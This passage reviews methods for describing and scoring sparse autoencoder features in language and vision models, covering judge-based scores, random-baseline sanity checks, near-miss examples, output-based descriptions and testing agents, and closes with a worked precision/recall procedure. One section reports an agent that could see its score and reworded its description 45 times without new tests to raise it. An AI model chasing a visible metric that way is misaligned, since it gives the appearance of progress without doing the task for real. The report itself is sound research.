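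- Responsiveness uses existing texts from the top and lower parts of the activation range. The judge says whether each one fits the description, and the score measures whether the fitting texts have higher activations than the rest, with the same formula.
- Purity uses the same judgments to measure whether high activations occur only on texts that fit. It is closer to recall than to precision, although Feldhus and Kopf use "purity" for precision.
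- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the described concept, so it concerns the feature's effects and not its extension.

One feature in the paper responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". This description scores high on responsiveness and purity because the existing texts that strongly activate the feature mention a belt, but low on clarity because the feature doesn't activate on new texts about belts. A score based only on existing texts would not have shown that the description is too broad.

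The four scores can also reveal problems that a high simulation score doesn't. *FADE* evaluated descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons written by an explainer fine-tuned on descriptions with good simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores were only slightly above average in clarity and responsiveness, and were below average in purity. Selecting for high simulation scores therefore favoured neurons whose strong activations included more text that the description didn't cover.

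Of the scores, clarity also differed most between two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, it averaged 0.43 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with about 65,000. Responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. The drop in clarity fits Tian and colleagues' finding that new texts activate the features of wider SAEs less often, but clarity also depends on the description. *FADE* suggests that wider SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to name the exact concept.

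These scores still depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to a description and 79% of those it rated as a clear fit, but only 45% of those it rated as a partial fit. *FADE* excludes partial fits, which makes the scores more stable but removes many of the borderline texts that would distinguish a slightly broad description from an accurate one.

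### High scores from random baselines

Researchers also use description scores to judge SAEs, assuming that features with accurate descriptions are ones the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for trained models. As a control, they kept a trained model but gave each input token a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance.

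These high scores may be correct. Random weights still turn the same word into a similar list of numbers each time, so an SAE can find features for particular words. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models were usually active on fewer distinct tokens than features from the trained ones. A description like "the word 'harbour'" may be accurate for such a feature even if the model has learned nothing about harbours.

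In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from up to 15 top examples each, then classified 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. The restricted SAE scored 0.87, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

The restricted SAE in this comparison was still partly learned. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, but it could still reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. For comparison, two random directions in the main model tested, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could also freely change the weights that determine when each feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze those weights at random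 values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

A high score therefore doesn't establish that an SAE has found the directions a model uses. The result doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, or that the descriptions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. The score can still detect large differences. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons in a model with enforced sparsity scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

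Small differences are harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, note that such scores mix the interpretability of a feature with the quality of the models that describe it and judge the description. Also, with only 50 random negatives, descriptions of rare features could have a precision of 90% for one SAE and 10% for the other with almost no effect on the scores. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore weak evidence about whether the two sets of descriptions are equally precise.

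## Giving the explainer weaker activations, near misses and effects on output

A good scoring method can expose a faulty description, but the explainer needs evidence beyond the top examples to write a better one. Weaker activations can show what a narrow description leaves out, and inputs that don't activate the feature can show what a broad one wrongly covers. Some researchers also give the explainer information about the feature's effects on the model's output, although these effects may reveal little about which inputs activate the feature.

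### Weaker activations

Once a pipeline has recorded a feature's activations, collecting weaker examples takes almost no extra work, but researchers have to choose how to spread them across the range of activations. Sampling by rank orders the active inputs by activation and draws the same number of examples from each tenth, while sampling by interval divides the activation range into bands of equal width and draws the same number from each band.

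Sampling by rank and sampling by interval can produce very different examples. Suppose the earlier feature, with 10,000 active inputs and exponentially distributed activations, has an average activation of 1 and a maximum of about 10. If we rank the active inputs by activation and take two from each tenth, more than half of the examples will have activations below 1. If we divide the activation range into ten equal bands and take two from each, nearly half will be above 5, although fewer than 1% of the active inputs are. Sampling by rank is close to drawing active inputs at random, so the size principle applies again. Sampling by interval still over-represents the strongest inputs, though much less than a top list does.

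Weaker activations add noise, which Paulo and Belrose measured with an odd-one-out task. Each question had five short texts, four of which activated an SAE feature at a similar level while the fifth didn't activate it. People found the fifth text 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other four had the strongest activations. Weak activations made the task harder for both people and language models, but accuracy stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy was above 75% even at low activations.

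In a variant, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range than the other four. When that text came from the weakest tenth and the others from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong text apparently fitted the pattern better than the weak ones. An explainer that saw only weak examples might therefore miss a pattern that a few strong ones would make obvious.

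An explainer that tries to cover every stray activation can also produce a vague label, as happened with the feature for leftover food. This may be why descriptions improved only slightly on average when Paulo and colleagues added weaker examples.

Leaving out the extremes made a larger difference in a study of image features. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had GPT-4.1 label features and then use each label to classify up to 200 other images, half of which activated the feature. For microscope slides of tissue, labels written from the most strongly activating images had an F1 score of 63.6%, while labels written from images drawn at random above the 40th percentile of activation scored 69.9%. For satellite images, the scores were 65.0% from the most strongly activating images and 71.2% from images above the 50th percentile. Starting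 at the 10th percentile instead lowered the F1 score by about a point or less in both datasets, so the exact cut-off made little difference as long as the examples didn't all come from the very top.

Meissen and colleagues blame outliers and a lack of variety among the strongest examples. A feature for weakly stained tissue, for example, may respond most strongly to an empty slide. Their third dataset, of computer-generated faces, has few such outliers. On that dataset, the labels improved from 59.3% to 65.0% as the cut-off rose from the 10th percentile to the 80th.

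### Near misses

Only inactive examples can rule out a description that is too broad, and random ones rarely do. For the citrus feature, a random sentence from the corpus of 10,000 has a 1.6% chance of ruling out "fruit", while a random sentence about fruit has an 80% chance.

One such sentence can rule out an explanation that fits the top examples. In the number game with strengths, learning that the feature is inactive on 10 would eliminate "all even numbers, most strongly powers of two".

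Patrick Winston made near misses central to machine learning of concepts in 1970, with a program that learned ideas such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. Two upright blocks with a third on top form an arch, but not if the uprights touch. Since the gap is the only difference, the program could conclude that an arch needs one. If the structure had differed from an arch in five ways, the program couldn't have told which difference mattered.

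Voorspoels and colleagues reported in 2015 that a less similar negative example, one from a different category, sometimes made people more willing to generalize from a positive one. If someone says that lemons have a property and bricks don't, people may infer that food in general has it. The effect appeared when people believed that a helpful person had chosen the examples, and disappeared when they believed the examples were random. Nobody seems to have tested explainers for this, but an explainer given lemon sentences and a passage about tax law could similarly conclude that the feature responds to food in general.

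### Finding near misses in text

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that feature descriptions are too broad and ignore polysemanticity. They address the breadth by searching for sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, and using these to try to falsify a description. To account for polysemanticity, they replace the single phrase with a structured description made of components. A tree-based procedure then refines the description over several rounds.

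The component format suits features like the one that responds to chess and tax law, because describing such a feature takes a list. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the format and the tree-based procedure improved descriptions. They also say that the similar negatives exposed biases in existing methods, which is consistent with the arithmetic for "fruit".

Near misses can also come from other features in the same SAE. EleutherAI proposed finding a feature's neighbours by the cosine similarity of their directions, then using texts that activate those neighbours to test whether a description can separate similar contexts. McCann's discrimination score uses the same idea but picks neighbours by how much their active inputs overlap.

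Examples from neighbouring features should be especially good at revealing what a feature misses. Random text that doesn't activate the Arabic-script feature would rarely include the prefix "al-", which that feature missed, but the second Arabic feature's examples would include it.

However, features with similar directions don't always represent similar content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. About 1% of SAE features point partly along it, and two such features can look similar for that reason alone. These few features matter because researchers often start with the features that most affect the model's predictions, and in GPT-2, about 94% of the top 50 by that measure were of this kind.

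### Contrast images

An image often contains several things, so the top images for a feature may share an object unrelated to it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If many of its top images show cats sitting in cartons, an explainer may label the neuron "cat".

One method pairs each of a neuron's top-activating images with the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below its average. A vision-language model then sees the two sets side by side and must name what appears only in the top-activating set. If both sets contain cats, for example, the model can propose "carton" or "cat in carton" rather than "cat".

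They also use the contrast images to choose among candidate labels. A separate model, CLIP, turns images and text into lists of numbers of length 1 that can be compared directly. If p is the list for a top image and q the list for its contrast image, the method replaces p with

p − γ(p · q)q

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that p is 0.6 × carton + 0.8 × cat, that q is purely cat, and that the two directions are at right angles. Without the correction (γ = 0), "cat" fits better than "carton", by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ at 0.5 the cat part falls to 0.4 and "carton" wins. A larger γ removes more of the cat, but if the two concepts overlap it also removes some of the carton, and any other content of the contrast image distorts the result further.

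Bouanani and colleagues report more faithful and more specific labels on natural images and on photographs of skin lesions. But an image with below-average activation can still activate the neuron. If a neuron is weakly active on most images, the contrast images could include things it responds to, and the label would then exclude them. This risk is small for an SAE feature that is zero on nearly every image, because its average is close to zero.

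Meissen and colleagues got less encouraging results for near misses. They compared labels written with no negative examples, with random ones, with similar real images and with synthetic images. To choose a similar image, they shifted an image's representation along the feature's direction and found the real image closest to the result. To make a synthetic one, they used a diffusion model to generate an image from the shifted representation. The table gives F1 scores for labels by GPT-4.1, using the better of two versions of the similarity search.

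| Negatives shown to the explainer | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Synthetic images | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Using similar real images as negatives produced worse labels than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images which differ only in the relevant concept are rare, which would be Winston's problem of too many differences. A synthetic image can differ from the original in only one way. This worked for faces, where the model can remove a hat or glasses. It did not work for concepts such as "open water", because it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like with the water removed.

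The test may also understate the benefit of near misses if its inactive images are a random sample. This could explain why near misses didn't improve the scores, but not why they lowered them by two to six points.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used a test that consists of near misses. They chose 1,000 SAE features for each benchmark and, for each feature, five pairs of images that look alike to the network but activate the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to say which image in each pair activated the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. It based its answer on a written description or on example images. These are the results for features of DINOv3:

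| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description written from top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activation images helped in every case, by about six or seven points for birds and cars but only two for ImageNet. The gain may be smaller for ImageNet because it covers a thousand kinds of object, so an arbitrary negative may show an object unrelated to the top examples. In a collection of bird photographs, even an arbitrary negative shows a bird and is therefore fairly similar to the top examples.

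The interventions are pairs of reconstructed images. Gu and colleagues raise or lower the feature's activation in the relevant parts of an image, add the resulting change to the network's own activations, and decode the sum into an image. These pairs can distinguish two features active on nearly the same regions, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. Accuracy gains were mostly one to three points, but on ImageNet accuracy fell by three points when only top images accompanied the interventions.

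Since the model saw the images themselves, the benchmark shows that low-activation images contain useful information, but not that an explainer could put it into words. The only written descriptions it tested came from top-activating images. They did worse than the images they summarized, even though the same model wrote and used the descriptions.

### What a feature promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes features by what they do to the model's output. In that paper, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) try two ways of collecting the evidence:

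- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for the next token. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest results and the 50 with the lowest. This needs no text at all.
- TokenChange runs 32 random prompts through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature forced to a high value. The explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

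They tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model generated text, then did the same for each of two other features. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

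Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test, while the two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, did better on the output test. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from top examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For one group of Gemma 2 SAE features, descriptions from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange.

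One of their examples shows why the answers differ. A feature is active mainly on text about competition in business, and it promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". "War" is a fair description of the feature's effect, but as a description of where the feature is active, it would presumably be wrong about most texts on actual battles.

Even so, giving the explainer both kinds of evidence often improved scores on the input test too. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The promoted tokens may help an explainer choose between descriptions that fit the top examples equally well. The exception was a method that generated several descriptions of each Llama neuron from its active inputs and kept the one that best predicted activations. Its descriptions passed the input test 90% of the time without any output evidence, slightly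 more often than those from the combinations.

The input test is also lenient, because a description can pass even if only one of its five sentences strongly activates the feature. A pass therefore doesn't show high precision, and the test doesn't measure recall, so it can't show whether the promoted tokens make descriptions less broad or less narrow.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output evidence to find text that activates Gemma 2 features previously thought to be dead, which had no top examples to read. But *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of features directly predict output tokens. The others may act mainly through later layers, in which case a list of promoted tokens would be little help in interpreting them.

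### Reading the feature's direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip example texts. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it processes a fixed prompt, and fine-tune its later layers so that it outputs a description of the feature. The trained model can describe features it was not trained on, including features of other SAEs. They do this partly to avoid running a large corpus through the model for each new SAE. They also argue that descriptions inferred from top examples are superficial because they state what the examples have in common rather than what the feature represents.

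However, the training data come from Neuronpedia, where an explainer had inferred the descriptions from top examples. Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter out the worst descriptions and trained on up to 48,000 of the rest. If explainers sometimes write "lemons" and sometimes "citrus fruit" for similar features, training may average out some of the errors. But if they nearly always write "lemons", the new model will learn to do the same.

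The main test measured how often a new description agreed with Neuronpedia's, as judged by a language model. In the best layer of the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the descriptions agreed for 52% to 56% of features in two general samples and for 80% in a group of features that the SAE's training prioritizes. In the latest layer tested, agreement on the general samples was only 25% to 27%. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, never reached 20% on them. Agreement doesn't establish correctness, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because a description that corrected one of Neuronpedia's mistakes would count as a disagreement.

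Even with better training data, an explainer that reads an SAE feature's direction could miss exceptions to when the feature activates. The direction determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active, but a separate list of weights and a threshold determine which inputs activate it. Training fits the two together, so the direction usually gives some information about those inputs. But in the simple model of feature absorption, the "starts with S" feature keeps the same direction when it stops being active on "short", so a perfect reading of that direction would still be "words that start with S".

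## Testing a description with new inputs

A researcher can run any text through the model and measure the feature's activation, whereas a child learning a word mostly has to wait for other people to use it. A researcher who is unsure whether a feature responds only to lemons or to all citrus fruit can test a sentence about oranges. Such tests provide the negative examples that Gold's learner lacked and let the researcher choose them.

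The size principle doesn't apply to test sentences that a researcher makes up, because they aren't a random sample. Their value depends on whether the description could fail the test.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied how people choose tests for a hypothesis. He told 29 psychology students that the sequence 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each fitted, and announced the rule when they felt sure of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

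Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had proposed an average of eight sets each, many of which conflicted with their ideas about the rule. The 22 had proposed an average of fewer than four, most of which agreed with their ideas.

One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. More sets of this kind could never have corrected her, because they are all increasing and so fit Wason's rule too. Trying 6, 4, 2 would not have helped either, because both rules exclude it. She needed a set that broke her rule but fitted Wason's. Her next three announcements all described equally spaced numbers in different words. Then she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer.

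### Which tests expose which error

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that whether to test cases outside a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. The student's rule was too narrow, so she needed a case outside it to find the mistake. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", her rule would have been too broad, and testing 1, 3, 5, which fits her rule, would have exposed the mistake.

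Klayman and Ha also considered tests that start from a known case instead of a prediction. For a feature, this gives four kinds of test:

| Start with | Check whether | Can expose a description that is |
|---|---|---|
| A text that fits the description | The feature is active | Too broad |
| An input that activates the feature | The description covers it | Too narrow |
| A text outside the description | The feature is active | Too narrow |
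| An input that leaves the feature inactive | The description covers it | Too broad |

The first test fails at a rate of one minus precision, and the second at a rate of one minus recall. For rare features, these two are far more efficient than the others. The fourth test is the part of detection that uses random inputs, and it seldom reveals that a description is too broad. The third has the same weakness, because a rare feature is inactive on almost any random text.

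Wason's students began with only one example that fitted the rule, so they could make little use of the second test. A researcher can usually find many active inputs in a corpus. These are especially useful for a polysemantic feature. If a feature responds to both chess and tax law, someone testing the label "chess" might write about draughts or bridge but would be unlikely to think of tax law.

In Wason's game, one contradiction was enough to reject a rule. Klayman and Ha point out that when even the best rule makes some errors, a single failure is only some evidence against a rule. Even the best description of a feature with scattered gaps will make some errors, so a test should estimate how often a description fails.

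### Choosing revealing inputs

A text outside the description is more useful if the researcher chooses it to test a rival description. Suppose "lemons", "citrus fruit", "fruit" and "food" all fit the top examples. If the feature is active on a sentence about apples, "fruit" and "food" remain, and if it isn't, "lemons" and "citrus fruit" remain. A second sentence can decide between those two, although a feature that is inactive on some texts that fit its correct description would need several sentences at each step.

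Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, calculated how much a learner can gain from pairs of similar inputs with opposite labels. Suppose a concept contains every number from 0 up to an unknown cut-off below 1. A learner who asks about one number at a time, halving the remaining range, needs about ten questions to find the cut-off to within a thousandth. If each answer also includes the nearest number with the opposite label, one question is enough, because that number marks the cut-off. Two such questions are enough to find a box with sides parallel to the axes, in any number of dimensions.

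The learner gains this much only if it knows that the extra example is the nearest contrasting one. If the extra example can be any contrasting one within a distance the learner chooses, finding the cut-off takes about as many questions as before.

A researcher can approximate the nearest text that doesn't activate a feature by changing an active text one word at a time until the feature switches off. Which text is nearest depends on how one measures distance, and Mansouri and colleagues show that a measure that suits one set of concepts can mislead for a slightly different set. For example, a researcher studying a citrus feature would learn more by replacing "lemon" with "grapefruit" than with "demon", even though "demon" is only one letter away.

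### Agents that run the tests

Testing thousands of features by hand would take too long, so several groups have given the work to agents built on language models. Language models don't always choose good tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues had them play the category game described earlier, where the hidden category was always broader than the examples suggested. Models that mostly proposed items fitting their current hypothesis won less often (rank correlation −0.78).

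In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two prompts on number games like Wason's. In one, they told the model to make its next set of numbers the opposite of the last in some respect. In the other, they asked it to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Across six models that reasoned before answering, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In five models that answered directly, the first prompt raised the rate from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

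Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that tests descriptions of SAE features, with GPT-5 in every role:

1. From a feature's ten top examples, it writes four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature and runs it through the model.
3. Depending on the activation, it accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
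4. When it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or run out of turns, a review step can request more tests, including texts that should leave the feature inactive.
5. It combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description, which can list several meanings.

Neuronpedia had described one feature of Qwen3 4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE found that the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" and narrowed the description to "can't". This was the first kind of test in the table, because "won't" and "don't" both fit the original description.

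Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. They measured the share of new sentences written from a description that activated the feature above half of its highest known value. Averaged over the 12 layers, this share was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on existing text differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE's larger advantage on the first measure isn't surprising, because SAGE mostly tests texts that fit its hypotheses and that measure also uses texts written to fit a description. The measure also favours narrow descriptions.

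Some of SAGE's other tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Neuronpedia had described a Gemma 2 2B feature as responding to locks in multithreaded code, and SAGE confirmed that the feature was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door." That result rules out a label that covers all locks, but Neuronpedia's label did not cover door locks, so the result supports it as much as SAGE's.

### Rival hypotheses and matched controls

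*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, which keeps several competing hypotheses throughout. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It proposes revisions based on where the best hypothesis does worst, and stops when the same hypothesis keeps ranking first and new controls give no unexpected results. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

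One feature had the description "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The agent noticed that the texts that activated it were in informal French. Texts written from the old description activated the feature no more than the controls did, but texts written from the best new description activated it much more.

The overall results are less convincing. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each run could produce four revised hypotheses and had only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

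Twenty-four texts are also a small sample. Two of the French hypotheses had almost the same wording, but texts matching one activated the feature far more than the controls did (d = 2.53), while texts matching the other activated it less (d = −0.72).

Describing a feature with FeatureExplainer takes about 17,000 tokens and costs only about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, but this is still 34 times the cost of a one-step description. At that price, describing the 64 million features that had Neuronpedia pages in early 2026 would cost about $390,000.

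*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later agent, DAFI, which uses far more computation, about 760,000 tokens per feature, but also describes the feature's effect on the output. DAFI's input score combines the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature with the share of texts just outside the description that don't. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, using a similar amount of computation. DAFI has an advantage in this comparison because it revises its descriptions using the same score.

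DAFI can also start without a corpus by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. Descriptions that began this way scored 88.5%. This search finds every input of this form that activates the feature, but it can't find a trigger that needs a longer context, such as citrus fruit after a number.

### When the agent works for the score

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that did no better than the method it was meant to improve. They first checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, and judged 19 faulty. Seven had the wrong scope, seven were for features better described by their effect on the output, two were wrong, and three were hard to read.

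An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could look at examples from the whole activation range, write matching texts and near misses, and try to disprove its own hypothesis. On 27 features, its descriptions averaged 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi and 68% for interpretability researchers who investigated the same features by hand.

The agent could see its score while it worked. In one run, it tested four theories, then reworded its description 45 times without further tests, for a gain of about 2%. Like Wason's student, it kept the same rule and changed only the wording. In other runs, it replaced a correct description with a worse one or forgot earlier findings. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

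Judging by the human scores, the measure seems to have been part of the problem. A researcher described one feature as active on "so" or "thus" before "far" and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions more accurate and think the qualifications in them confused the scoring model. They also suspect that many of the features have no clean one-sentence description. With 27 features and one SAE, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

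The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which makes it more suitable for a few important features than for a whole SAE.

### A worked procedure

A researcher can test a description for both kinds of error before relying on it. Suppose an explainer has labelled a feature "citrus fruit" and the threshold is zero. The numbers here are invented.

1. List rival descriptions that fit the same top examples, such as "lemons" and "fruit", and try sentences on which they disagree. Here the feature is active on sentences about oranges and inactive on sentences about apples, so "citrus fruit" survives.
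2. Have a language model write 100 varied texts that fit the description, and check that they do. If 60 activate the feature, precision is about 0.6.
3. Draw 50 active inputs at random from a corpus, mix them with inactive ones, and have a judge who can't see the activations decide which the description covers. If it covers 45 of the 50, recall is about 0.9.
4. Compare the 40 texts that failed in step 2 with the 60 that succeeded. Suppose 55 of the 100 texts are about the fruit itself, and 54 of those activate the feature. The other 45 are about products such as lemon juice or marmalade, and only 6 of those do.
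5. Change the description to "citrus fruit, but not juice or other products", and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new texts and inputs. The old ones suggested the change, so they can't also test it.

The first description is too broad. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.50 to 0.69 for precision and 0.79 to 0.96 for recall, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Recall divided by precision estimates the ratio of inputs that fit the description to inputs that activate the feature. Here it is 0.9/0.6, so "citrus fruit" covers about one and a half times as many inputs as activate the feature. This estimate is rough because texts written by a language model aren't a random sample of everything that fits a description.

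If the 40 failures have nothing in common, rewording the description probably won't help, and it is better to report the description with its precision. If several of the five active inputs that the description missed share a topic, testing new texts on that topic will show whether the description needs a second part.

Step 3 needs a random sample, but many pipelines save equal numbers of examples from different levels of activation. The researcher can still use these by giving each level its true weight. Suppose another feature has 10,000 active inputs, and the saved examples are 20 from each of three levels:

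| Activation | Active inputs in the corpus | Covered by the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 900 | 16 |
| Low | 9,000 | 8 |

The description covers 44 of the 60 examples, or 73%. But low activations make up 90% of the extension and only a third of the sample. The correct estimate weights each level by its share of the active inputs:

0.01 × 100% + 0.09 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% ≈ 44%

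Most of the uncertainty comes from the low level, so any further examples should come from there. Examples from the high level alone would have given an estimated recall of 100%.

A perfect result can also mislead when the sample is small. If 30 matching texts all activate the feature, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, because a description that fails 9.5% of the time would pass 30 tests in a row 5% of the time. In general, n successes in a row rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. FeatureExplainer writes 12 matching texts for each hypothesis, and 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 22%. SAGE's review step calls for at least two or three tests per hypothesis, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. Showing that a description fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. The texts also have to be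 properly varied, since 300 versions of one sentence about lemons test little more than a single version does.
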